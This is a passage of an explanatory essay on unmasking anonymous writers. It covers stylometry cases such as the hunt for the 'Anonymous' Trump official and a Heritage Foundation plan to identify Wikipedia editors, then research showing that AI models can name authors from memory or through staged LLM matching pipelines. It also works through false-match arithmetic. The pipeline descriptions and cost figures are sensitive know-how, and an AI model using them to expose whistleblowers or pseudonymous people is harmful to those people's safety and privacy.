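The best-documented attempt to find a government insider through their writing led to the wrong person. On 5 September 2018 the *New York Times* published an opinion article by an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration, who described working from within to frustrate parts of the president's agenda. Trump suggested it might be treason and urged the attorney general to investigate.

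Ainsworth and Juola disclosed that a major news organisation had asked Juola whether he would be willing to analyse the article. They thought that the official would probably be fired if named by an expert, and that suspected sympathisers might be fired too. In their view, only a scientifically validated analysis would be good enough.

Amateurs were less cautious, and much of the public guessing focused on the unusual word "lodestar". Linguists interviewed for Global News' *What forensic linguists say about the mystery author* (2018) thought small, common words might be better clues. Other people compared the article with officials' tweets. Wolfram's *Authorship Forensics from Twitter Data* (2019) describes one such analysis, which gave Trump himself the highest score by a narrow margin. Tweets made poor reference texts because they are very different from a newspaper article.

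The search inside the White House became more serious in November 2019, when the same author published a 260-page book, *A Warning*. Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, conducted his own investigation. He closely analyzed the book's language and phrases, which he wanted to compare with a list of suspects, according to a Daily Beast report quoted in Political Wire's *Peter Navarro Hunts for 'Anonymous'* (2020). In December 2019 he reportedly gave the White House chief of staff a 15-page memo that pointed clearly to Victoria Coates, the deputy national security adviser, without naming her. The chief of staff dismissed it, according to The Independent's *Top Trump adviser had colleague exiled from White House*, citing Politico.

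In *Here's 'Anonymous,' Trump Aides Say, and How They Outed Her*, Sperry (2020) cited unnamed people familiar with the investigation who said White House investigators had considered and dropped more than 30 other suspects, then run Coates's published work through author identification programs. According to these people, her work matched the sentence structure, grammar and punctuation of Anonymous.

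The investigators wouldn't share their analysis in detail, so Sperry made a separate comparison in *Coates Linguistic Fingerprints Appear to Match Those of Anonymous* (2020). Both writers used "like-minded", "clear-eyed" and "curry favor". Both also used the rare word "sextant", Coates in describing a land survey near Pompeii and Anonymous as a metaphor for moral values. Sperry acknowledged that some of the shared traits were common among foreign policy writers, but thought the two had too many in common for coincidence. But Coates had written several books and dozens of columns, and anyone who searches that much text for words that also appear in another book will find some. Sperry gave no figures for how often other officials in the same field used these words.

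On 28 October 2020 Miles Taylor, a former Department of Homeland Security official, revealed that he was the author, and the newspaper and his publisher confirmed it. If the investigators did not examine Taylor's writing, no comparison could have identified him.

Writing analysis probably helped build the case against Coates, but it doesn't seem to have first drawn attention to her. One of Sperry's sources said that her presence at early meetings during the presidential transition "put her high on the suspect list". Navarro's memo also relied on guesses about the author's life, including that Anonymous was a woman with several children. The evidence that investigators used identification software is weaker than the evidence for Navarro's search, because it comes only from Sperry's unnamed sources, who were defending a conclusion that turned out to be false.

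Coates denied the accusation, but in February 2020 the administration moved her from the White House to the Department of Energy. A senior official said the move was unrelated to the speculation, according to Fortune's *Amid 'Anonymous' fallout, National Security Council adviser reassigned* (2020). Another official later told Politico there was "no question" that Coates had lost her job because of the memo. Both officials spoke anonymously, and the reason for the move remains disputed. When Sperry's articles appeared in April 2020, Coates denied the claim again and was considering legal action, according to Axios' *First look* (2020).

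### The plan to identify Wikipedia editors

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, planned to "identify and target" volunteer Wikipedia editors whom it accused of publishing antisemitic content. The Forward revealed the plan in January 2025, after obtaining slides that Heritage had sent to Jewish foundations and other possible donors. Wikipedia editors mostly work under pseudonyms, and the site's rules forbid unmasking them.

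*Wikipedia Editor Targeting* (2025), a set of Heritage Foundation slides, proposed using software to find similarities in style, repeated phrases and subject matter across articles. It also proposed searching hacked data for reused usernames, using fake accounts to provoke editors into revealing information, and sending them links that would record details of their devices and locations. According to The Forward, Heritage also planned to use facial recognition.

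Heritage would have needed writing by the same person under their real name, or one of the other methods, such as a hacked email address, to attach a real name to a pseudonym. Stylometry also works poorly on Wikipedia articles because many people edit the same sentences. It works better on the discussion pages, where editors write and sign their own comments.

The Forward could not establish whether the work had begun, and no known public report shows that Heritage carried it out. A Heritage spokesperson said she could not answer questions about which editors it wanted to identify or what it meant by targeting them. Tamzin Hadasa Kelly, a longtime editor, told The Forward that the plan was "scary" but that its methods were familiar. Earlier attempts to unmask editors had usually come from personal conflicts or loosely organised online campaigns, and a well-funded organisation would have been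 a new kind of opponent.

The plan had consequences even without evidence that anyone carried it out. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's infrastructure, prepared to extend protections it had developed for editors in authoritarian countries. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Prepares for 'Increase in Threats' to US Editors* describes a programme to give temporary usernames to people who edit without logging in, so that their internet addresses are no longer public. Wikimedia already deleted or anonymised the addresses behind edits after 90 days, and had a programme to help pay for some editors' legal defence. In March 2025, Wikipedia's editors blacklisted Heritage's website, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Blacklist Heritage Foundation* (2025).

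These measures make it harder to trace an editor through technical records, but everything the editor writes stays public in the edit history. Some language editions let people register a second account with administrators for work on controversial articles. A style comparison could link the second account to the first without any help from Wikimedia.

### An asylum seeker who wanted a match

*Stylometry and Immigration* (Juola, 2013) describes an activist who faced removal from the United States and sought asylum on the basis of anonymous articles against his home government. He had earlier published articles under his own name in his home country, and a match between these and the anonymous ones would support his claim for protection. Juola changed the identifying details to protect him, calling him Bilbo Baggins of Mordor and his language Elvish.

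His lawyer hired Juola's firm. The man supplied ten signed newspaper articles, about ten years old, and eleven recent anonymous ones from a news website. Juola left out one of the anonymous articles because it was in English. If the man hadn't written the anonymous articles, anyone with internet access could have. Juola therefore collected 160 political articles by five other journalists who wrote in the same language, to see whether the anonymous articles were closer to the man's writing than the other journalists' articles were.

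The program broke every article into word trigrams, which are sequences of three adjacent words, and averaged the man's signed articles into a profile. It then measured how far each of the other articles was from that profile in two ways. Cosine distance depends on how often a writer uses each sequence, while Jaccard distance depends only on whether the writer uses it at all. Lower numbers mean greater similarity.

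| Articles compared with the man's signed work | Cosine distance | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|
| The anonymous articles | 0.884 | 0.735 |
| Journalist 1 | 0.944 | 0.807 |
| Journalist 2 | 0.952 | 0.739 |
| Journalist 3 | 0.958 | 0.853 |
| Journalist 4 | 0.953 | 0.747 |
| Journalist 5 | 0.953 | 0.778 |

The anonymous articles were the closest to the man's work on both measures, although on the second they were only 0.004 closer than one journalist's articles. Standard statistical tests on the cosine distances found no significant difference, because individual articles varied so much. Juola used a simpler argument based on rank. If someone else had written the anonymous articles, they would be one of six sets by other people, each equally likely to be the closest to the man's work. The chance of the anonymous set ranking first would then be one in six, or 16.7%.

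That is not the chance that a stranger wrote them. It is the chance that the test would favour the man if a stranger had. Even if the test would always favour the true author, the result is at most six times as likely if the man wrote the articles as it is if a stranger did:

$$\frac{P(\text{closest}\mid\text{he wrote them})}{P(\text{closest}\mid\text{a stranger wrote them})}\leq\frac{1}{1/6}=6$$

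If the two measures were independent, the chance of a stranger's work coming first on both would be one in 36, or about 2.8%. Juola conceded that they almost certainly were not, since both used the same trigrams from the same articles. He concluded only that the figure lay between 2.8% and 16.7%. Wrongly treating ten tests that agreed as independent would lower the figure to one in 60 million, which can make weak evidence look overwhelming.

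The rank argument also assumes that a stranger's articles would be no more likely to resemble the man's than the five journalists' articles would. Another opponent of the same government might share his subjects and favourite phrases, which would make a false match more likely. But his style could also have changed over ten years, which would make a true match harder to find.

Juola ran no further tests because the man's lawyer decided the extra confidence was not worth the cost or the risk of a result that would weaken the case. A lawyer is entitled to make that choice, but it means one side decided when to stop testing. Juola thought the result might be enough for a civil case, which a party can win by showing that its account is more likely than not. The judge let the man stay, and Ainsworth and Juola confirm that he eventually received asylum. There was other evidence, so it is unclear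 how much the analysis contributed.

The man chose to be identified, supplied the reference texts and could keep the result within his legal case. His former government could have found the same signed articles in old newspapers and the anonymous ones online. Evidence this weak should not convict anyone, but it might have been enough for the police to question him if he had still lived there.

### Juola's warning

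Juola's company, Juola & Associates, advertises that its clients range from "billion-dollar multinational corporations" to people seeking political asylum. In *Detecting Stylistic Deception* (Juola, 2012), he observed that whistleblowers and activists need anonymity, but so do kidnappers and terrorists. He later demonstrated a verification method on a well-known case of anonymous political activism in *The Rowling Protocol, Steven Bannon, and Rogue POTUS Staff* (Juola, 2019).

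In 2020 Juola warned that authorship analysis of social media had a high risk of abuse. People often protect themselves by keeping a pseudonymous account separate from their professional life, but he pointed out that this has limited use if a computer can match the account's writing style to a professional website that carries their name. A successful match also gives the software more text by the same person, which makes further analysis easier.

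He worried as much about profiling writers as about identifying them. Employers already looked through applicants' social media, and he feared that they would start using software to screen the posts for signs of mental illness. Rejected applicants would struggle to challenge a test they didn't know they had taken. He also imagined attackers using people's writing to find those with epilepsy, though he admitted this was close to science fiction. In 2019 attackers had sent flashing images to followers of the Epilepsy Foundation's Twitter account, but they had assumed that many of the followers had epilepsy and had not analyzed their writing.

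Juola gave no example of a dissident or whistleblower identified through stylometry, so his warning was a prediction about what the technology would allow. The White House search and the Heritage plan show that powerful people have wanted to use it this way, but neither is a confirmed case of stylometry finding the right person. Successful searches may stay secret, as they may in police work.

He was pessimistic about most remedies. He thought that decades of teaching people about computer security had failed, that governments had a poor record on online threats, and that companies such as Facebook might put profits first. Users, he thought, could do little except leave social media or have another person or a program rewrite everything before they posted it. He wrote that researchers had arguably created the problem and were in the best position to develop protections against it.

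## What have general-purpose AI models made possible?

The tools described so far compare an anonymous text with reference texts that somebody has collected. General-purpose AI models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini have made two other methods practical. A model can sometimes name the author of a text without any reference texts, because its training data included other writing by the same person. A model can also do much of an investigator's work by picking out what an anonymous person has revealed about their life and searching for somebody who fits, which can succeed even if the writer disguises their style.

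### Naming an author from memory

The journalist Kelsey Piper drew attention to the first route in an April 2026 article for The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She gave Claude Opus 4.7, then a new model from Anthropic, 125 words from an unpublished draft about a foreign television series, and it named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other well-known bloggers. Opus 4.7 also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. With her unpublished fantasy novel, it needed about 500 words to identify her. In case the model had got her name from her account, Piper repeated the first test through the API (the interface programmers use) and asked a friend to run it on his own computer. Opus 4.7 named her both times.

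Piper has published a great deal under her own name. When she tried passages by friends who hadn't, the model failed to name them, but some of its wrong guesses came close. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it named Piper and another member of the same channel. Piper took this as a sign that friends pick up each other's writing habits, which could make a whole group of friends recognisable.

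Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, found the same result less alarming. Mills thought the model had mistaken an unknown writer for the best-known person who writes that way. Mills had a blog and more than ten years of Tumblr posts, yet Claude could not name Mills even from a complete post that accidentally included the blog's title.

Stevens reported the opposite in *Claude knows who you are*. Stevens claimed to be one of the most minor writers on the internet, but Opus 4.7 reliably identified Stevens from two new paragraphs about a wrestling move, a subject Stevens had hardly ever mentioned online. In a separate chat, the same model replied that it did not know who Stevens was. Each of these tests involved one writer, or one writer and a few friends, so they don't show how obscure a person has to be to stay safe.

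### The test on unpublished reviews

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested models on 18,677 texts. They gave each model one text at a time and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Every text was either private or newer than the models' training data, so a model could not have memorized it with a name attached.

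The largest set consisted of 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Reviewers judge papers anonymously, and the conference had never published these reviews or revealed who wrote them. Only one member of the team, who had helped run the conference, handled the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, did so for 5%.

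A real adversary could often do better, because they would have some idea of who the author might be. ICML had published a list of 3,672 reviewers, about ninety times as long as the engineering company's list of forty. When the researchers added this list to the question for 2,000 of the reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. Fable 5.2 therefore found the author of about nine in ten of the reviews that it could have got right.

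Peer reviews contain clues to the reviewer's identity besides style, such as recommendations of the reviewer's own papers. Among 1,559 reviews from journals that publish them, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those but only 17% of the rest. The subject of the paper under review was little help. Opus 5.5 guessed the reviewer correctly 2% of the time from the paper's title and abstract alone, compared with 28% when it had the review.

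In one case that Fable 5.2 got right, the reviewer had described themselves as mainly a wellbeing researcher and had made a specialist point about economic growth and happiness. According to Fable 5.2's explanation, these details left only a few experts, and British spelling and slightly foreign phrasing ruled out most of them. Such explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer. Piper found that the reasons it gave for naming her were often nonsense, even though the name was right. Still, the models appear to use both content and style, so a writer can't rely on changing only one of them.

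### Who the models recognise

Desai and colleagues also tested Fable 5.2 on 1,258 recent Reddit comments, each at least 200 words long. It gave the correct username for 31% of them. Its accuracy depended heavily on how much the commenter had posted in the same forum over a year.

| Posts and comments in that forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 correct | Opus 5.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
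| 1–50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

Even without revealing a real name, a model that recognises someone's writing could link a secret second account to their main one. Accuracy also varied by forum. Fable 5.2 was right about 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers and 13% in one for questions about anthropology. The researchers suggest this may be because AI companies train their models on more text about programming.

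Heavy posters also wrote more of the test comments, which raised the overall score. Fable 5.2 identified 26% of the 860 users at least once.

These differences probably arise because a model retains more about people whose writing it processed more of in training. AI companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers couldn't check this directly. Instead, they gave each model a name or username, without any text, and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of the ICML reviews by people it had rated 3 and none of those by people it had rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor of which accounts it could identify than the number of posts was, with an AUROC of 0.89 against 0.78.

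Anyone can therefore get a rough idea of their own risk by asking a model about themselves. A low rating is only mildly reassuring, since Stevens got a denial from a model that could name him. The rating also doesn't indicate the risk from later models.

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, can make up for a model's weak familiarity with an account. Fable 5.2 named nearly 90% of the Reddit accounts it rated very familiar, whether the effort was low or at its maximum. With maximum effort, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% for accounts it rated a little familiar, and from zero to 8% for unfamiliar ones. Only about twenty accounts were rated a little familiar, so the size of that gain is uncertain, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most on accounts they rated that way. Language models also recall obscure facts better when they reason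 more. A searcher willing to pay for more computation can therefore identify people whom a quick question would miss.

The results for fiction help settle the disagreement between Mills and Stevens. The researchers measured authors' fame by their number of ratings on the book review site Goodreads. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed every story by someone with more than 10,000 ratings, half of those by people with 1,000 to 10,000, and 4% of those by people with no profile on the site. Mills was right that obscurity still protects most people. But of 39 stories by authors with fewer than 100 ratings, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed seven and Opus 5.5 only one. Anthropic released the two models seven weeks apart.

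Longer texts are also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. A short message to a journalist gives a model less evidence than a long memo, although Piper's 125 words show that brevity may not protect a well-known writer.

### Sorting good guesses from bad ones

Confidence scores can make a model's answers useful to someone who doesn't already know the author, even if the model is wrong most of the time. The researchers asked each model to state how confident it was in every name it gave. Across the stories, research papers, Reddit comments and published reviews combined, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time. It stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right.

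Fable 5.2's confidence scores are much too low to be read as probabilities, which is why answers with scores as low as 25% were so reliable. The scores are still useful for ranking answers, because the right ones mostly score higher than the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, about 270 would be right and 730 wrong. The 250 answers above the cutoff would include about 217 of the right ones and only 33 of the wrong ones. Somebody who ignored everything below the cutoff would discard a fifth of the correct names and more than 95% of the false ones.

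This works better with some models than others. At the same cutoff, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol a little over half the time, and DeepSeek's model 7% of the time. The 87% also depends on who wrote the texts. Many of these writers were academics, published authors or active Reddit users, and the figure could be lower for anonymous tips from people who have never published anything.

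The tests required no special skill or equipment. The author-naming experiments cost roughly $2,700, excluding some runs the team left out of its estimate. The models rarely refused to answer through the API. Having another model reword the texts lowered accuracy but didn't remove the risk. Opus 5.5 could also write convincing imitations of some of the Reddit users it recognised.

### Matching what people reveal

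People who have published little under a recognisable name may still have told strangers a lot about themselves. An anonymous poster might live in a city of a million people and work in industrial safety, as one in a thousand residents does. That leaves 1,000 people. If the poster also keeps bees, as one in fifty of them does, 20 are left. If the poster went to a conference that one in twenty of those attended, only one person fits. Real details overlap in messier ways, but a few ordinary facts can still identify someone. In the blog post *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen suggests that people ask themselves whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts.

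Long before language models, researchers showed that anonymous data could be traced to the people behind it. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov did this by matching anonymous Netflix film ratings with public profiles on IMDb, a film website. Their method needed data organized in tables, with a film, a score and a date. Forum posts aren't organized that way, so someone had to read them, and few people were important enough to justify the time.

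Language models can do the reading. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, divided the work into four stages:

1. Extract. A model goes through a person's posts and summarises whatever could help to identify them, such as their profession, home town, interests and habits of writing.
2. Search. Software converts each summary into numbers and selects the closest candidates from a large collection.
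3. Reason. A model compares the unknown person with the shortlisted candidates and picks the best match, or nobody.
4. Calibrate. Each proposed match gets a score, and the searcher discards those below a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false matches but also fewer people found.

Traditional stylometry tries to filter out a text's topic, whereas this method relies mainly on what people write about, with style as at most one clue among many. The researchers withheld their code to make misuse harder.

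### Finding people's accounts, and finding their names

In the main experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 real LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, among about 89,000 active users. They knew the right answers because these 987 people had linked to LinkedIn in their forum profiles. Before the test, a model removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts.

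The full method found 45.1% of the people at 99% precision, or about 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. A version of the 2008 method, adapted to details such as employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%. Searching by similarity without the reasoning stage found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from having a model examine the shortlist.

The 45.1% is a rough figure, because so few errors are allowed that one or two more can move the threshold a long way. In a separate test of how the number of candidates affects results, recall at the same precision was 33% with all 89,000 users. Both figures are far higher than the older method could achieve.

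This experiment started with a known person and looked for their pseudonymous account, as an employer would to find out what its staff write online. The researchers also tested the reverse, from account to person, with an AI agent (a model that can search the web and choose what to look up next). They gave the agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, again without direct identifiers. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. At that price, trying every account on a 10,000-person forum would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which a company or a well-funded campaign group could afford.

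The agent did less well on Reddit. It named 13 of 25 people who posted in academic forums, with five wrong answers, and 9 of 36 who had asked for career advice, with one wrong answer. The researchers think the career posts contained fewer distinctive details, because many discussed software engineering in general terms without mentioning an employer or project.

All of these people had openly linked their accounts to their real identities or used their own names, so they may have revealed more than a careful whistleblower would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles in the agent test were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so the method would probably identify a smaller share of people who are trying to stay anonymous. They expect the rate of false matches to change less, because a well-calibrated system should decline to answer when it has little evidence.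 That seems reasonable, but they could not test it on people who were hiding, because nobody could have checked the answers.

One experiment did involve people who had been promised some protection. Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had described their past research, and it proposed 11 names. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine correct. They can't be certain, because Anthropic did not publish the scientists' identities, but the result is worrying for whistleblowers. A scientist's description of a project can lead to a published paper with their name on it, and a memo about a failed safety test may describe its author's work just as closely.

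### How much a person has to give away

To include people who had not linked their accounts, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves. One test used only opinions about films, comparing what 9,781 people had written in Reddit's main film forum with what they had written in smaller ones. At 90% precision, the method matched 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

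Another test split each person's history by date, leaving a one-year gap between the two parts. This resembles someone abandoning an account and later opening a new one, as a drug seller or a dissident might. The best version of the method still matched about a third of the people at 99% precision, from a pool of 10,000 candidates. The test was easier than many real searches, because someone who changes accounts for safety may also change what they write about, and these users had no reason to.

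### Larger crowds

A bigger crowd offers less protection than one might expect. In the Hacker News experiment, the method found 68% of the people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, both at 90% precision. The results roughly follow a straight line if each step along the axis multiplies the number of candidates, N, by ten:

$$\text{Recall (\%)}\approx 98.35-8.88\,\log_{10}N$$

Recall was 90% with ten candidates and 82% with a hundred, so small groups offer very little anonymity. A company's list of suspects is often between those sizes. Recall falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in candidates. If that trend continued, it would be 45% with a million candidates, although nobody has tested the method at that scale.

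### People who have no match

In most of these experiments, everyone the researchers searched for was somewhere in the pool. In practice, many people have no second account to find, and any match for them is false. Lermen and colleagues studied this by adding 5,000 Reddit users who had no counterpart among the candidates. Precision then depends on π, the share of people searched for who do have a match:

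$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+\pi W+(1-\pi)F}$$

R is recall. W is the share of people with a match for whom the method names the wrong person, and F is the share of people without a match for whom it names anyone. As π falls, the last term grows, and false matches start to outnumber true ones unless F is extremely small.

The researchers calculated that a strict enough threshold would solve this, but a test with 5,000 unmatched people is too small to confirm it. They estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the method could find at least 9% of those people at 90% precision. In a search for a million people, 100 would have a match and the method would find nine of them. To keep 90% precision, it could make only one false match among the other 999,900 people. Even if the test produced no false matches, the true rate could be as high as six in 10,000, which would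 mean about 600 false matches for the nine correct ones.

Lermen and colleagues call their conclusion a conjecture. The test shows that the method can return no match when it finds no good one, but it can't show that someone could safely use the method to search a whole population for a few people.

### When the searcher already has samples

General-purpose models can also do the older task of comparing a text with reference texts, often without special training. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested the case where a reviewer has a few guesses about who wrote an anonymous paper. The candidates were all experts in closely related subjects, so the general topic could not reveal the author. The language models did better than human reviewers, who could not reliably pick the right person.

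For larger collections, Lirui Zhang and Huishuai Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, compared texts in a knockout tournament. A model selects from each small group the text most likely to share an author with the anonymous one. The winners go into new groups until only a short list remains. The method found texts by the same author among tens of thousands of candidates far more often than chance would. The researchers tested it on anonymous reviews, blog posts and emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

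*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, by Boyang Zhang and Yang Zhang (2026), shows most clearly how much difference the writing samples make. Their agent measures features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, then gives the measurements to a language model, which judges whether two news articles have the same author. With one suspected journalist, the agent's F1 score rose from 0.67 with ten of that person's articles to 0.83 with 500, and most of the gain came from the first 300. Comparing the overall similarity of the texts, without measuring style, never scored above 0.50. With ten suspects instead of one, the agent's score fell to 0.36.

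When the agent had no suspect or stored collection to work from, it searched the web for possible authors. The right author was among its 20 candidates for only 1.2% of the articles, and it never identified anyone correctly. When the researchers gave it a database of journalists and their work, the right author was among the 20 candidates 78% of the time and came first in the final ranking 8% of the time.

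The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so its failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 78% of 90 reviews from the Nature family of journals without using a database. The gap in results between 10 and 500 samples is more likely to last, because more samples give any method more evidence of how someone writes.

### Who is exposed to which method

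| Method | What the searcher needs | Who is most exposed | Who is harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the author from memory | The text and access to a strong model | People with a lot of public writing, under a real name or a long-used pseudonym | People who have published little |
| Matching personal details | Posts that describe the writer's life, and public information to match them with | People who have mentioned their work, home or interests over several years | People who reveal little or have no public profile |
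| Verification against reference texts | Writing that the suspect is known to have produced | People whose employer or government holds their emails and reports | People whom the searcher has not thought to suspect |

The biggest change is for adversaries with no special access. A private group that wanted to unmask an anonymous critic used to need a suspect or a great deal of time. It can now ask a model for a name or pay a few dollars for an automated search. This mainly threatens people who write a lot in public, such as bloggers, academics, journalists and regular forum users.

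If the engineer who wrote the safety memo has never published anything, a model would probably fail to name her from memory, and a stranger would have nothing to compare with the memo. But her employer has a short list of suspects and can compare the memo with her emails, even if she stays off social media.

Some whistleblowers could be identified from both their public and their private writing. Government scientists publish papers, hospital doctors write for medical journals, and security researchers keep blogs, while their employers store everything they write at work. In the ICML experiment, a list of possible authors raised the model's success rate from 55% to 76%, even though the model had no private writing to compare. An employer would have both the list and the private writing, which suggests that it could identify an employee more easily. The employee can't withdraw either kind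 of writing, because deleting an old blog doesn't remove it from models that have already trained on it, and the company keeps its own copies of the emails.

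## How often would these tools point to the wrong person?

The risk of a wrong match depends on the number of people searched as well as the quality of the tool. Half of the pairs in a balanced test are true matches, but in a real search usually only one person on the list wrote the text, and each of the others is another possible wrong match.

### One author in a crowd

Suppose a tool recognises 85% of true matches and wrongly flags 15% of other people. That is close to VeriDark's result on Agora, where the model judged about 85% of pairs correctly. An agency uses the tool to compare an anonymous post with the writing of 10,000 people, one of whom wrote it. The tool flags about 1,500 of the 9,999 innocent people, and has an 85% chance of flagging the author too. With N people on the list, a recall of R and a false positive rate of F, the chance that a flagged person is the author is:

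$$P(\text{author}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{R}{R+(N-1)F}$$

The chance that a flagged person is the author here is 0.85 divided by about 1,501, or roughly 0.06%. With only 20 suspects, the tool flags about three innocent people on average, and the chance rises to 23%.

The agency could choose a stricter threshold, at which the tool recognises only 30% of true matches but wrongly flags only 0.1% of other people.

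| People on the list | Innocent people flagged, lenient threshold | Chance that a flagged person is the author | Innocent people flagged, strict threshold | Chance that a flagged person is the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 3 | 23% | 0.02 | 94% |
| 40 | About 6 | 13% | 0.04 | 88% |
| 10,000 | About 1,500 | 0.06% | About 10 | 3% |

These illustrative figures assume that the author is on the list, that everyone on it was equally likely to be the author before the tool was run, and that the tool is equally likely to make a mistake about each of them. They still show why a match that would be strong evidence against one of 20 suspects is very weak evidence against one of 10,000 forum users.

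The strict threshold misses the author 70% of the time, so it is worse than the lenient one at clearing people. Each of the 20 suspects starts with a 5% chance of being the author. That chance falls to 0.9% for someone the lenient tool doesn't flag, but only to 3.6% for someone the strict tool doesn't flag. An employer would also be wrong to treat a missing flag from the strict tool as proof of innocence.

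A false positive rate of 0.1% is also hard to prove. If a tool makes no false matches in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A vendor would therefore need to test about 3,000 different-author pairs without an error. The experiment on German videos had 30 such pairs, so even with a perfect result, the true rate could have been as high as about 10%.

### When the author is not on the list

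If all 20 suspects are innocent, the lenient tool still flags three of them on average. If its mistakes are independent, it flags at least one person in 96% of such searches. When the author is on the list, the tool flags 3.7 people on average, so the employer can hardly tell from the number of flags whether the author is missing.

A strict threshold helps much more here, since it flags someone in only 2% of searches through 20 innocent people. But the investigator has to allow for the possibility that the author is missing. The 94% in the table falls to 88% if there is an even chance that the author is on the list, and to 60% if the chance is one in ten. Few leak investigators can estimate that chance reliably, and the White House investigators who settled on Victoria Coates may never have compared Miles Taylor's writing.

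The ten-user Reddit test by Manolache and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often outsiders would be misidentified. Adding an "Other" option, learned from the same dark web forum, lowered the model's accuracy on the ten users' ordinary comments from 81.2% to 74.8%. When the test also included outsiders, the model was right for 73.9% of all comments. If outsiders wrote one in eleven of the test comments, as they did in training, the model must have labelled only about 65% of their comments "Other" and attributed the rest to one of the ten users.

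### What a likelihood ratio means

Forensic scientists try to separate the strength of a match from everything else that points to a suspect. Their usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is well established for DNA and still fairly new for texts, according to Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*. It compares the probability of the evidence, E, under two hypotheses. The prosecution's hypothesis is that the suspect wrote the text, and the defence's is that the suspect did not:

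$$LR=\frac{P(E\mid H_{\text{prosecution}})}{P(E\mid H_{\text{defence}})}$$

For a tool that simply flags people, the ratio for a flag is the recall divided by the false positive rate. It is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, at the lenient threshold and 0.30/0.001, or 300, at the strict one. To get from the ratio to the chance that the suspect is the author, a court or investigator also needs the odds before the comparison:

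$$\text{odds after the match}=LR\times\text{odds before the match}$$

With 20 equally likely suspects, the odds before the match are 1 to 19. A ratio of 300 raises them to about 16 to 1, the 94% in the table. With 10,000 people, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the same ratio gives a chance of only 3%.

A ratio of 300 means that the match is 300 times as likely if the engineer wrote the memo as it is if someone else did. Treating that as odds of 300 to 1 that she wrote it is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. It matters most in big searches, where each person is unlikely to be the author to begin with. In the asylum seeker's case, the ratio was at most six. A ratio of six would raise a 50% chance of authorship to 86%, but a 0.1% chance to only 0.6%.

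Investigators can also count the same fact twice. The engineer is on the company's list because she worked on the failed test. If the tool gives her a high score because her emails discuss that test, multiplying the odds based on the list by that score treats her work on the test as two separate pieces of evidence.

### Turning scores into ratios

Most authorship tools return a score, but a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning as evidence. Analysts have to calibrate the scores, much as a weather service checks that it rains on about 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. They run the tool on pairs of texts whose authors they know, then fit a formula that converts scores into likelihood ratios. Barlow and colleagues report that no existing verification method can produce a meaningful ratio without this step, and some may not be able to even with it.

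The pairs should resemble the texts in the case, which is difficult when the disputed text is unusual. Threatening letters, for example, are rare, and an analyst who also tries to match the writer's dialect may not find enough of them. There is no clear rule for how similar the texts must be. Analysts must also decide whether to build the different-author pairs around the disputed text or around the suspect's known writing, and this choice can systematically change the result.

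The defence's hypothesis raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide who else could have written the text. Suppose the engineer always uses an abbreviation that appears in the memo. The ratio is 300 if one in 300 members of the public would have used it, but only three if one in three of her colleagues would have. The lower ratio is the relevant one, because only her colleagues knew about the test.

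Researchers check calibrated ratios with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

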